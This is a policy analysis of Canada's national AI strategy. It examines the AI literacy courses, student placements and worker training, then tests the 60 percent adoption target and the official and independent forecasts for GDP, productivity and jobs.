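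Many colleges and universities had been developing their own AI courses for three years before the federal strategy, according to Education News Canada's *Beyond literacy, students need to be fluent with AI* (2026). Others have hardly started. Signal49 Research's *Preparing an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026) found that many institutions lacked the resources and guidance to expand their efforts. It also found that progress was held back because people were unsure what AI literacy meant and some teaching staff were reluctant to experiment. A ready-made national course would help these institutions most.

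The initiative doesn't clearly define literacy either. When BetaKit asked Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, what would make an average Canadian AI literate, he replied, "I'm not sure I have a specific metric". He prefers to talk about giving people agency. That is a reasonable aim for a public course, but it will be hard to measure, so the government will probably report how many people took part.

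### Tools and lessons for students

The strategy also promises all post-secondary students access to "trusted AI agents". An agent is software that can carry out a task in several steps, such as collecting figures, analysing them and drafting a report, whereas a basic chatbot mainly answers questions. The Prime Minister's Office says the promise covers every field, from the arts to medicine. The strategy's list of new funding does not include a separate amount for this promise.

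Students already have more experience with AI than most people. In the 47-country survey, 83 percent of students used AI regularly in their studies, mostly through free public tools. More than three-quarters had felt unable to finish their work without it and had relied on it for tasks they could have learned to do themselves. Using an agent might teach students to delegate work and check the results, which would be useful to employers. It could also deepen their dependence on AI, so the work instructors assign with agents may matter more than access to them.

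The government is putting $30 million into CanCode, which pays non-profit organizations to teach coding, AI and other digital skills from kindergarten to grade 12. This can do very little for the adoption target, because most of these students will not be making decisions for a business by 2034. A child who starts kindergarten in 2026 will be about 13 then, and a student now in the last year of high school will be about 25.

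### Placements in small firms

The government splits its promise of up to 90,000 jobs and placements for young people, which are partly meant to support small businesses and non-profits, among these programmes:

| Programme | Jobs and placements |
|---|---|
| Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs | 45,000 |
| Skills for Success and other initiatives | 35,000 |
| Mitacs ADOPT and AI+X | 10,000 |

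The Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs help employers pay young workers, and Mitacs, a non-profit, places students and researchers with companies. Skills for Success is mainly a training program, so some of the 35,000 may not involve working for an employer.

Student placements could raise the adoption rate more directly than courses, because they bring someone who understands AI into a firm that may have no one who does. A student who spends a summer at a machine shop can see which tasks take the most time, try an AI tool on one of them and show the owner the result. The owner then doesn't have to imagine how AI might be useful, which many owners seem to find difficult.

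If each of the 55,000 places in the first and third groups went to a different firm that did not yet use AI, and all of those firms adopted it, the national rate would rise by about 4 points. That is more than the regional initiative and LIFT together could add directly. The real effect would be far smaller, because some students will go to non-profits, some firms will take several students, and a firm that offers an "AI-related" job is quite likely to use AI already. If half of the places went to different firms that did not use AI, and a quarter of those firms kept using it after the student left, the gain would be about 6,900 firms, or half a point.

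The value of a placement depends heavily on whether the firm keeps using AI afterwards. In the British voucher trial, the extra innovation among subsidized firms was no longer detectable after a year. A student who leaves a working system and a trained colleague will do more for adoption than one who leaves a report. At little cost, the government could favour placements in firms that have never used AI and ask the owners a year later whether they still use it.

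### Training for people already at work

The government's plans for workers are less definite. In the launch release, the Prime Minister's Office promised training for everyone from mid-career professionals to front-line workers, including training led by employers. In the strategy, the government says only that it will "assess" training for mid-career workers in order to expand employer-led training nationwide. It also says colleges and polytechnics will work with small and medium-sized firms on "hands-on adoption", which sounds more useful to an owner than a general course.

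Workers and job seekers can already find short courses, including AI courses for particular industries, through a training platform on Job Bank, the federal employment website. The government is spending $50 million over five years to modernize the site, but some of that money pays for AI that matches people with jobs.

In September 2025 the federal government gave $9 million to Amii's AI Pathways programme to train nearly 5,000 energy workers. That is about $1,800 per worker, roughly 145 times the literacy initiative's funding per student or teacher. This more specialized training could change how an energy company works, but it would barely raise the adoption rate, because the sector has few firms and the larger ones may already use AI.

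Amii is also working with RRC Polytech in Winnipeg on an AI curriculum for early childhood educators. The curriculum could reach more small employers, since many daycares are small. A course for one occupation can also focus on the work its students do.

Large employers say they already provide a good deal of training. In KPMG (2025), 82 percent of business decision-makers said their organization offered training in generative AI, but only 48 percent of employees thought their employer's AI training was sufficient. The figures come from different surveys and may both be right, since a company can offer training that its staff find inadequate.

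### From trained people to businesses that use AI

Students can bring AI into firms once they graduate. A student who takes the three-hour course at the start of a four-year degree in fall 2026 will graduate in 2030, four years before the target date. Graduates of shorter college programmes will start work sooner.

The new graduates also have to find jobs in firms that don't yet use AI, and very small firms rarely hire for this purpose. Statistics Canada asked businesses that used AI in spring 2026 how it had changed their training or staffing:

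| Change because of AI | Users with 1 to 4 employees | Users with 100 or more | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained existing employees | 24.0% | 68.1% | 32.0% |
| Trained existing executives | 15.6% | 51.7% | 21.6% |
| Hired employees with AI skills | 8.2% | 32.8% | not given |
| Used outside consultants or vendors | 10.7% | 30.2% | not given |

Among the smallest firms, 19.9 percent used AI, and 8.2 percent of those users had hired someone with AI skills, which is 1.6 percent of all firms of that size. Large firms that use AI are about four times as likely as the smallest AI users to hire for these skills, so graduates who have them may mostly help companies that already count as adopters.

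Even in a small firm, a new employee's skills may not affect the adoption count. If a graduate drafts quotes with a chatbot and the owner doesn't know, the firm will still report that it doesn't use AI.

Owners have the most direct influence on the adoption rate, yet none of the initiative's three courses is designed for them. Linke says the student course is "more focused on workforce readiness", while the public course has a more civic focus. A bakery owner who takes the public course will learn how AI works and how to recognize bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. This could make her a more careful user, but a 90-minute course for the whole country has little time to cover what AI could do in a bakery. The planned assessment tool comes closer to covering this.

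Teaching people to judge AI will often support adoption, but it may also lead some owners to decide against AI. The government says it wants Canadians to have the judgment to question AI where it does not serve them. A restaurant owner who finishes the course and concludes that AI would save him very little has learned what the course was meant to teach, but his decision lowers the chance of reaching 60 percent.

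### Whether training leads to adoption

The Statistics Canada figures show that a business can start using AI without formal training. About 68 percent of businesses using AI had not reported training their employees, and 78 percent had not reported training their executives. Only about 6 percent of all businesses used AI and had trained employees because of it, and about 4 percent used AI and had trained executives. Many people probably learn by trying a tool or asking a colleague, which a survey about staffing changes would miss.

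These figures can't show whether training causes adoption, because the agency asked only businesses that already used AI. Even a comparison with non-users wouldn't show which came first, since a manager might take a course and then buy an AI tool, or buy the tool and then send the staff on a course. The agency's question about changes "due to AI use" suggests that the training came after adoption.

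A lottery could test the effect of a grant, but not of a free course open to everyone. To test the course, the government could send personal invitations to a random group of owners who don't use AI and later compare them with similar owners it did not invite. Some invited owners would ignore the invitation and some of the others would find the course themselves, but the calculation can allow for both.

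In a hypothetical trial, 25 percent of the invited owners and 5 percent of the others take the course. A year later, 23 percent of the invited group and 21 percent of the other group use AI. The invitation has raised attendance by 20 points and adoption by 2 points. If it affected adoption only by getting people to take the course, then the course added:

(23 − 21) ÷ (25 − 5) = 0.10

That would be one new adopter for every ten owners who attended because of the letter. With 5,000 owners in each group, the trial could detect the difference with reasonable confidence. It could also send some owners to the general course and others to one built around their trade, which would show whether owners need to learn more about AI or about its uses in their own business.

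## What reaching 60 percent would do for output and jobs

If 60 percent of Canadian businesses used AI, the economy could gain a lot or almost nothing, depending on how much of their work they did with it. The Government of Canada expects a 3 percent rise in GDP, worth nearly $200 billion, and up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031. It also cites a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity, the output from each hour of work, by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year before the strategy has any effect. It gives no source or method for any of these figures, and they are hard to reconcile.

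### Three percent and $200 billion

Canada's GDP is roughly $3.2 trillion a year, so 3 percent of it is just under $100 billion, about half of the $200 billion the government promises. The figures fit better if the $200 billion is a running total to 2031, as Hemmadi and Osman reported. For example, gains of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 percent of GDP in five successive years would add up to about $200 billion. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) also ties the money to "the next five years". On this reading, the economy would be about $100 billion a year larger by 2031.

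Several published estimates are close to $200 billion but cover different periods. The Conference Board of Canada's *Canada's AI Economy* (2025) projected up to $185 billion in economic value over two decades. The government cites an unnamed estimate that generative AI alone could add $187 billion every year by 2030, which is almost twice the government's own figure of 3 percent.

The Business Development Bank of Canada estimates that small and medium-sized firms that don't use generative AI are forgoing $150 billion in GDP. Small and medium-sized firms produce about half of GDP, and the bank found that 70 percent of them don't use the technology. If those non-users produce 70 percent of the output of all small and medium-sized firms, they would have to raise their output by about 13 percent to add $150 billion, which seems far too much to expect from subscribing to a chatbot.

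### The productivity forecast

The range of 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year probably comes from the OECD economists' forecast for the G7. To estimate the gain over ten years, Filippucci and colleagues multiply three things:

gain = improvement on each task × share of tasks AI can help with × share of firms using AI intensively

The estimate uses a 30 percent productivity gain on tasks where AI helps, the average of the three most precise results from experiments with workers. Gains in the experiments range from about 14 percent in customer service to as much as 56 percent in coding. The share of tasks AI could help with varies by industry, from 50 to 80 percent in fields such as finance and software to between 10 and 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. If that share were 40 percent across the economy, and intensive use rose from almost nothing to 60 percent of firms, productivity would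 rise by 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 7.2 percent. Over ten years, that is about 0.7 percent a year.

Even the low end of the official range of 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year would matter in Canada, where labour productivity has grown by only 0.45 percent a year in the mid-2020s, according to TD Economics. But over five years that range adds up to between 1.5 and 5.6 percent, so the promised 3 percent GDP gain is within what the government expects to happen anyway. This weakens the case for crediting the strategy with the gain.

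Other economists' estimates of the effect vary widely. Wyonch cites American estimates that run from 1.5 percent a year to less than 1 percent over a decade. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) puts the American gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to both labour and capital, at up to 0.9 percentage points a year. The OECD estimates for the G7 are based on what language models could do in 2023, in some scenarios with extra software built around them. Today's models can do much more, so the eventual gains and the effects on jobs could be larger than these forecasts.

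### Two economies at 60 percent

A firm that uses AI lightly counts towards Canada's target as much as one that uses it extensively, although extensive use can produce several times the economic gain. In the hypothetical economies below, all firms are the same size, and AI makes the work it is used for 17 percent more productive. Wyonch cites that figure as the average from studies of generative AI in particular tasks or departments.

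| | Firms using AI | Share of their work done with AI | Rise in national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy A | 60% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Economy B | 60% | 40% | 4.1% |
| Economy C | 30% | 40% | 2.0% |

Economies A and B would both meet Canada's target, but B would gain eight times as much as A. Economy C would fall far short of the target and still gain four times as much as A. For a 3 percent gain at 60 percent adoption, the adopting firms would have to use AI for about 29 percent of their work. That share would fall to 22 percent if large firms were more likely to adopt, so that adopters produced 80 percent of national output. These figures also assume that firms use the time they save to produce more.

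Using AI for that much of a firm's work usually means reorganizing the firm. The government describes Jenkins, an AI scribe that writes notes for hundreds of emergency doctors in Alberta and lets them see up to 20 percent more patients per shift. A hospital without enough nurses, beds and laboratory capacity for the extra patients won't get the full benefit, because patients will wait for those instead of for a doctor.

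When firms reorganize to use AI, their measured productivity dips or stalls while they train staff, clean up data and change routines, then rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm spends 5 percent of its working hours for a year setting up an AI system, which then raises output by 3 percent a year. The firm makes up for the lost hours only in the third year.

Much of this spending has yet to happen in Canada. Chawla and Arnburg report that in the Bank of Canada's December 2025 survey, about 20 percent of firms expected AI to raise their capital spending slightly over three years, and 10 percent expected an increase of a tenth or more. Some of the money will also leave the country. GDP counts only production inside Canada, so a firm's fees to an American AI supplier reduce the gain.

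These delays make the government's dates hard to accept. If adoption rose in a straight line from the baseline to the target, it would reach about 44 percent in 2031, when the jobs and, it seems, the $200 billion are due. Many of the firms using AI by then would have started only a year or two earlier and would still be paying for the change.

### Whether adopters became more productive

Experiments comparing similar people working with and without AI provide good evidence that it speeds up particular tasks. But a gain on one task is a much smaller gain for the whole firm. If AI makes a quarter of a firm's work 17 percent more productive, the firm becomes only about 4 percent more productive.

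Evidence on whole firms is weaker. The government's main industrial example is Maya HTT, a Quebec company whose 200 or more AI deployments raised production line throughput by an average of 17 percent. The government doesn't say what happened on similar lines without AI, or whether the factories sold the extra output. It also credits the deployments with more than 1,000 jobs "created and maintained", a figure that combines new jobs with jobs that might have survived anyway.

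Surveys of Canadian adopters mostly record what managers believe. Only a minority in KPMG's and Deloitte's surveys reported a return or lower costs, and such answers can't show whether adopters became more productive or were more productive to begin with. AI use is highest in finance, information and professional services, and among younger firms and the largest ones. These firms may be more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, such as better managers and more money to invest, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could overstate AI's effect.

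A better test would follow the same firms for several years before and after they adopt AI, and compare them with similar firms that haven't adopted it yet. If the adopters were pulling ahead before they adopted AI, it can't be the whole explanation. Even with this test, researchers could credit AI for gains that came from the new manager who bought it, so randomly assigning subsidies or advice would give a clearer answer.

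The results are weak partly because many firms never got beyond a trial. Wyonch cites a 2025 study by Challapally and colleagues in which 60 percent of companies had evaluated custom or enterprise AI systems, but only 5 percent had put one into production. The tools have improved much since then, and the share is probably higher now. Wyonch also reports that productivity growth across the G7 had not yet sped up as AI spread.

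### What the 250,000 jobs are

The government describes the jobs as coming "through the adoption of AI" in the strategy's list of outcomes, as "AI-relevant" in its skills chapter, and as "AI-related" in the launch release. The first description could include a driver hired because a bakery with better forecasts is selling more bread. The other two suggest jobs that involve AI itself. Canada now has about 150,000 jobs directly associated with AI, so on that reading the number would rise to 400,000 in five years. "AI-relevant" could also cover an existing kind of job, such as accounting, once employers start asking for AI skills.

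The government doesn't say whether the 250,000 jobs are a net gain, after subtracting the jobs that AI removes, but its GDP promise suggests they aren't. GDP equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked, and the government says the 3 percent comes "from labour productivity". If all of it does, total hours don't change, and job losses elsewhere must offset the new jobs. If the 250,000 jobs were a net gain, employment would rise by about 1.2 percent and GDP by more than 4 percent.

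### The forecast of half a million fewer jobs

The best-known forecast of job losses is in *Understanding the Influence of AI on Employment* (2026), from the Conference Board of Canada, which has since changed its name to Signal49 Research. It puts employment 555,000 below the baseline forecast in 2030 and 535,000 above it in 2045. The English summary swaps the two numbers, but the main text and the French edition, *Comprendre l'influence de l'IA sur l'emploi* (2026), give them in this order.

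The researchers matched descriptions of what AI can do, taken from American patents, with the tasks in each occupation. They concluded that AI could perform 53 percent of the tasks Canadians do at work. They then measured how industries' growth between 2005 and 2020 varied with their exposure to AI, used that relationship to estimate future productivity gains, and entered the gains into a model of the Canadian economy. In the model, firms cut staff first, and employment recovers later as higher productivity raises incomes and demand.

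This is a scenario rather than a prediction. It assumes that firms adopt AI fully over 20 years without obstacles, and the researchers say it illustrates the "maximum potential magnitude" of automation. The gap of 555,000 jobs below the baseline includes jobs that employers would otherwise have created, so not all of it would be layoffs.

The weakest step is the link between exposure and growth. Exposed industries may have grown for other reasons, and the data end before ChatGPT was released. Agriculture is the most exposed industry when measured by patents, at 76 percent, but the OECD economists put it among the least exposed. The patents cover sensors and automated monitoring, while the OECD economists looked at what language models could speed up.

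The choice of technology matters just as much in Signal49 Research's June follow-up, *Going All In on Automation* (2026), which adds robots, self-driving vehicles, connected devices and virtual reality. Truck drivers have nearly 16,000 extra jobs in 2045 in the January scenario, among the largest gains, but in the June scenario transportation and warehousing has about 150,000 fewer jobs than the baseline that year.

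| | Effect on jobs | Year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | Up to 250,000 new jobs | 2031 | Adoption on its way to 60% |
| The Conference Board of Canada | 555,000 below baseline | 2030 | Full adoption of AI over 20 years |
| The Conference Board of Canada | 535,000 above baseline | 2045 | The same |
| Signal49 Research | 1.2 million below baseline | 2032 | Full adoption of AI, robots and other automation |

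Employment in the June scenario falls by only 142,000 between 2025 and 2032, because most of the 1.2 million lost jobs are ones that would otherwise have been created. But unemployment peaks at 10.3 percent, compared with 5.8 percent in the baseline. The researchers say the peak is that high because they assume immigration stays the same while hiring stalls. By 2045, GDP is 11.7 percent above the baseline and employment has almost returned to it. The recovery depends on higher government spending that the researchers built into the model, and they left out the cost of buying and installing the technology.

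The government's figure of 250,000 new jobs connected with AI and the January forecast of 555,000 fewer jobs than expected can both be right, if 805,000 other jobs disappear or never open. Officials neither contested nor accepted the forecast at the launch, and one said the government had modelled a high-adoption scenario, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canada unveils a national AI strategy promising 250,000 jobs*. If that model estimates job losses, publishing it would show whether the 250,000 is a net figure.

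The official gain and the forecast loss both look too large for Canada in 2031, unless AI starts doing whole jobs that firms can hand over without much reorganization. Adoption would probably still be below 60 percent then, and much of it would be light. A firm that uses AI to draft a few emails has little reason to hire or lay off anyone.

### What employers expect

Employers expect smaller changes, and more of them expect to cut staff than to add staff. In the Bank of Canada's survey, 11 percent of firms that used AI or planned to thought it would reduce their staff over the next 12 months, and 8 percent thought it would increase their staff. Over three years, the shares were 18 and 9 percent. The Bank didn't ask other firms this question, so the results leave out those that may shrink because a competitor uses AI better.

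Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, about as many expected to add jobs as to cut them. Among larger firms, the share expecting cuts rose from 10 percent over one year to 21 percent over three, while the share expecting increases hardly changed. An adoption drive aimed at small firms may therefore eliminate fewer jobs than one aimed at large companies, though it would probably also raise output less.

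Firms in other countries gave similar answers. A survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Chawla and Arnburg, found that 26 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia expected AI to reduce their employment over three years, while 11 percent expected an increase.

These figures are counts of firms, and a small number of firms employ most workers. If all firms were the same size, and every Canadian firm that expected to change its headcount did so by 3 percent, employment would fall by about 0.3 percent, or fewer than 60,000 jobs. The true effect could be several times larger, because the firms most likely to expect cuts employ more people.

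The C.D. Howe Institute's *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?* reports that 89.4 percent of businesses that integrated AI in 2025 saw no related change in employment. But job seekers can be worse off even when no one is laid off. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while the rates at which people lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal for the two groups. A firm that decides not to replace a retiring clerk may not think of that as a change caused by AI.

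Young people are likely to feel a hiring slowdown first. Wyonch cites an American study in which employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to others, but held steady for more experienced workers. AI may not be the only cause, since employers hired unusually heavily after the pandemic and some slowdown was likely. If the pattern holds in Canada, many of the 90,000 placements promised to young people will replace entry-level jobs that employers once offered without a subsidy.

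### What to measure instead

The simplest improvement would be to measure how much firms use AI, as the Bank of Canada's survey already does. Statistics Canada could add a similar scale to its new survey at little cost. It could also publish the share of employees who work in firms that use AI substantially, so that larger employers would count for more. Both figures would distinguish Economy A from Economy B, though they would not show whether the AI worked.

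Deonandan would judge AI by its results, including productivity, public services and pay. Changes in productivity are the hardest of these to attribute to AI, because exchange rates, commodity prices and recessions also affect productivity. Statistics Canada plans to study how productivity relates to technology use. Following the same firms over time would help separate the effect of AI from any advantage adopters may already have had.

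The government defines shared prosperity as productivity gains that "flow into paychecks, not just profits". In Signal49 Research's scenario, profits rise faster than workers' incomes in the early years, although real hourly wages end up 14 percentage points higher than in the baseline. Comparing wages and profits each year in the Canadian industries that use AI most would show whether profits were in fact rising faster.

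The Bank of Canada's comparison of job-finding rates is a more useful measure of the effect on jobs than a count of new AI positions, because it includes people whom employers didn't hire and can show problems well before layoffs do. Publishing it by age would show whether young workers were finding it harder to get jobs even as the government counted their placements.
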